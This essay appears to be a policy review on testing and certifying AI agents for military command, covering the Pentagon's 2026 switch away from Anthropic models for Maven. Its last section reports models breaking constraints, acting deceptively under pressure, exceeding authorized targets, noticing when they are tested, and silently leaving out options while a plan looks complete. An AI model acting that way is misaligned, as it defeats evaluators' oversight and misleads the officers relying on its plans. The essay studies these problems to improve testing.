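A buyer can also clear the agent's memory at each change of watch, fix its list of tools, keep one model version and forbid new agents, which would remove some of the features that cause trouble. Richard and colleagues reasonably object that freezing the naval agent's memory would remove much of the agent's value. But a ministry could accept that loss for an agent that proposes targets and give more freedom to one that plans fuel deliveries.

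One proposed compromise is to keep a frozen copy of the certified agent and periodically give it the same inputs as the one in service. If the two disagreed on 4 percent of plans in the first week and 15 percent in the eighth, the original test evidence would be losing its value. Someone would still have to determine which agent was right, since some of the disagreement could come from useful new information.

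Human staff officers also vary, misremember things and misread orders, yet commanders trust them, which is a fair argument against demanding certainty from agents. However, armies have long experience of how officers fail, and a fault in a shared model can appear in every headquarters at the same time, unlike one officer's misunderstanding.

The review's evidence is also limited because it comes from public documents, and classified programs may have better methods. The review infers the problems from how agents and tests work and does not measure failures in command agents. Many of its proposed remedies come from early research outside the military. It gives a buyer good reason to demand the missing argument from a seller, but it does not show that agents already in service are unsafe.

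Its most practical recommendation is to set conditions under which an approval expires and name someone responsible for them. Approval of the drone-planning agent could lapse after 90 days, when anyone changes its model or tools, or when more than 10 percent of its plans differ from those of the frozen copy.

### Replacing the model beneath a working system

The Pentagon made a very large change of this kind in 2026, when it moved classified work from Anthropic's models to others. After a dispute over contract terms, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in early March and ordered a six-month phase-out. An appeals court upheld the designation in September (Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

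The most important system affected was Maven, Palantir's targeting software. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple. The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Both accounts can be true, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another.

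In Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026), sources who knew the systems estimated that replacing Anthropic's tools would take from three months to more than a year, and said operators would have to "re-validate" the replacements. The head of one contractor told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

The move went faster than that. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC reporting in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer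 (2026) had reported in August that at least one agency, the National Security Agency, was still allowed to use them.

*Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (The Star, 2026) gives the fullest public account of retesting. Starting in March, 25 "power users" from five regional military commands tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. The models responded differently to the same prompts, and users got better results by adjusting the prompts for each model. A senior official would not share scores or rankings but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation.

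In September, Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster. User preference is a good reason to choose an office tool, but it is weak evidence of a targeting program's accuracy, because users who do not check the coordinates may like a fluent answer that gets them wrong. If each of the 25 users had tried 40 prompts, an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers would have had a 63 percent chance of appearing, and someone would still have had to notice it.

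Testing a model outside Maven also leaves out the data, tools and workflows it will use there. The public accounts do not describe a regression test comparing the old and new models' errors on the same Maven tasks, though the Pentagon may have run one in secret. The quick migration does not show whether it did, since the early estimates could have been too pessimistic or officials could have shortened the checks.

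A useful retest could be quick. Testers could take 500 past planning tasks, save the responses of every database and tool, and run each task ten times on both the old and new models. Computers could do the 10,000 runs in parallel, and people could examine the plans that used a nonexistent report, omitted a friendly unit or came too near a protected site. If the new model queried a database that the old one had ignored, the saved responses would not include an answer, and testers would need a working copy of the whole command system.

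The users would also need retesting. Kahn worries that users who have learned to look for Claude's mistakes will keep looking for them after switching to a model that makes different ones. Evidence that officers caught 90 percent of bad plans with the old model should not be applied to the new one until they have practiced with it.

The Pentagon may soon replace models routinely. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and he expects rival companies to release models as capable as Anthropic's best every month or two. If three suppliers each released one every two months, the Pentagon would have 18 new versions a year to test. To keep up, it would need a standard set of Maven tasks to run on each new model.

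### When a model behaves differently outside the test

Even a careful retest can mislead if a model behaves differently under test conditions. Richard and colleagues cite research in which many leading models broke their constraints, or acted deceptively over several steps, when under pressure to achieve a result. Newer models were not reliably safer. A planning agent might therefore avoid the hospital in every low-pressure exercise but go too near it when a commander demands that the column be stopped at any cost.

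Two models from the same company can also behave very differently. OpenAI tested whether its models went beyond an authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A buyer who replaced Sol with Astra could expect an improvement on that fault, but the test did not measure other faults.

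Neither finding comes from tests of military command systems, so neither shows that a model in Maven behaves badly. The pressure or the stated purpose of a task could still affect how well a model works, so testers should vary both, as they vary the weather in a drone test.

Testers could give the planning agent the same road, column and hospital twice, described once as an exercise in an invented country and once as a live operation. If 5 percent of the plans were flawed under one description and 10 percent under the other, testers would need about 430 independent tasks under each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would probably miss it in a trial with 25 users unless each user completed dozens of scored tasks.

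Michael told reporters in February that he feared a model that "stops working" during a mission. An open refusal is a serious problem, but the officer at least knows to use another model or plan by hand. If the model leaves out the best route without any notice, the plan still looks finished, and the officer may not know anything is wrong. Testers therefore have to compare the quality of the model's work when the same task is described in different ways, as well as count refusals.

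Some models also recognize when they are being tested. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported that Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning much more often than Sol did, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research therefore gave its own test results less weight. A command agent can notice a clue as simple as a file name like "test scenario 7".

The buyer can reduce this problem by removing labels that identify a task as a test and by replaying real tasks with known correct answers. It can also mix a few of these tasks into the agent's normal work, provided that the command program blocks the resulting plans from reaching any unit. If the agent produced sound plans in 95 percent of labeled tests but only 85 percent of equally difficult hidden ones, the labeled tests would have overstated its performance by 10 percentage points.
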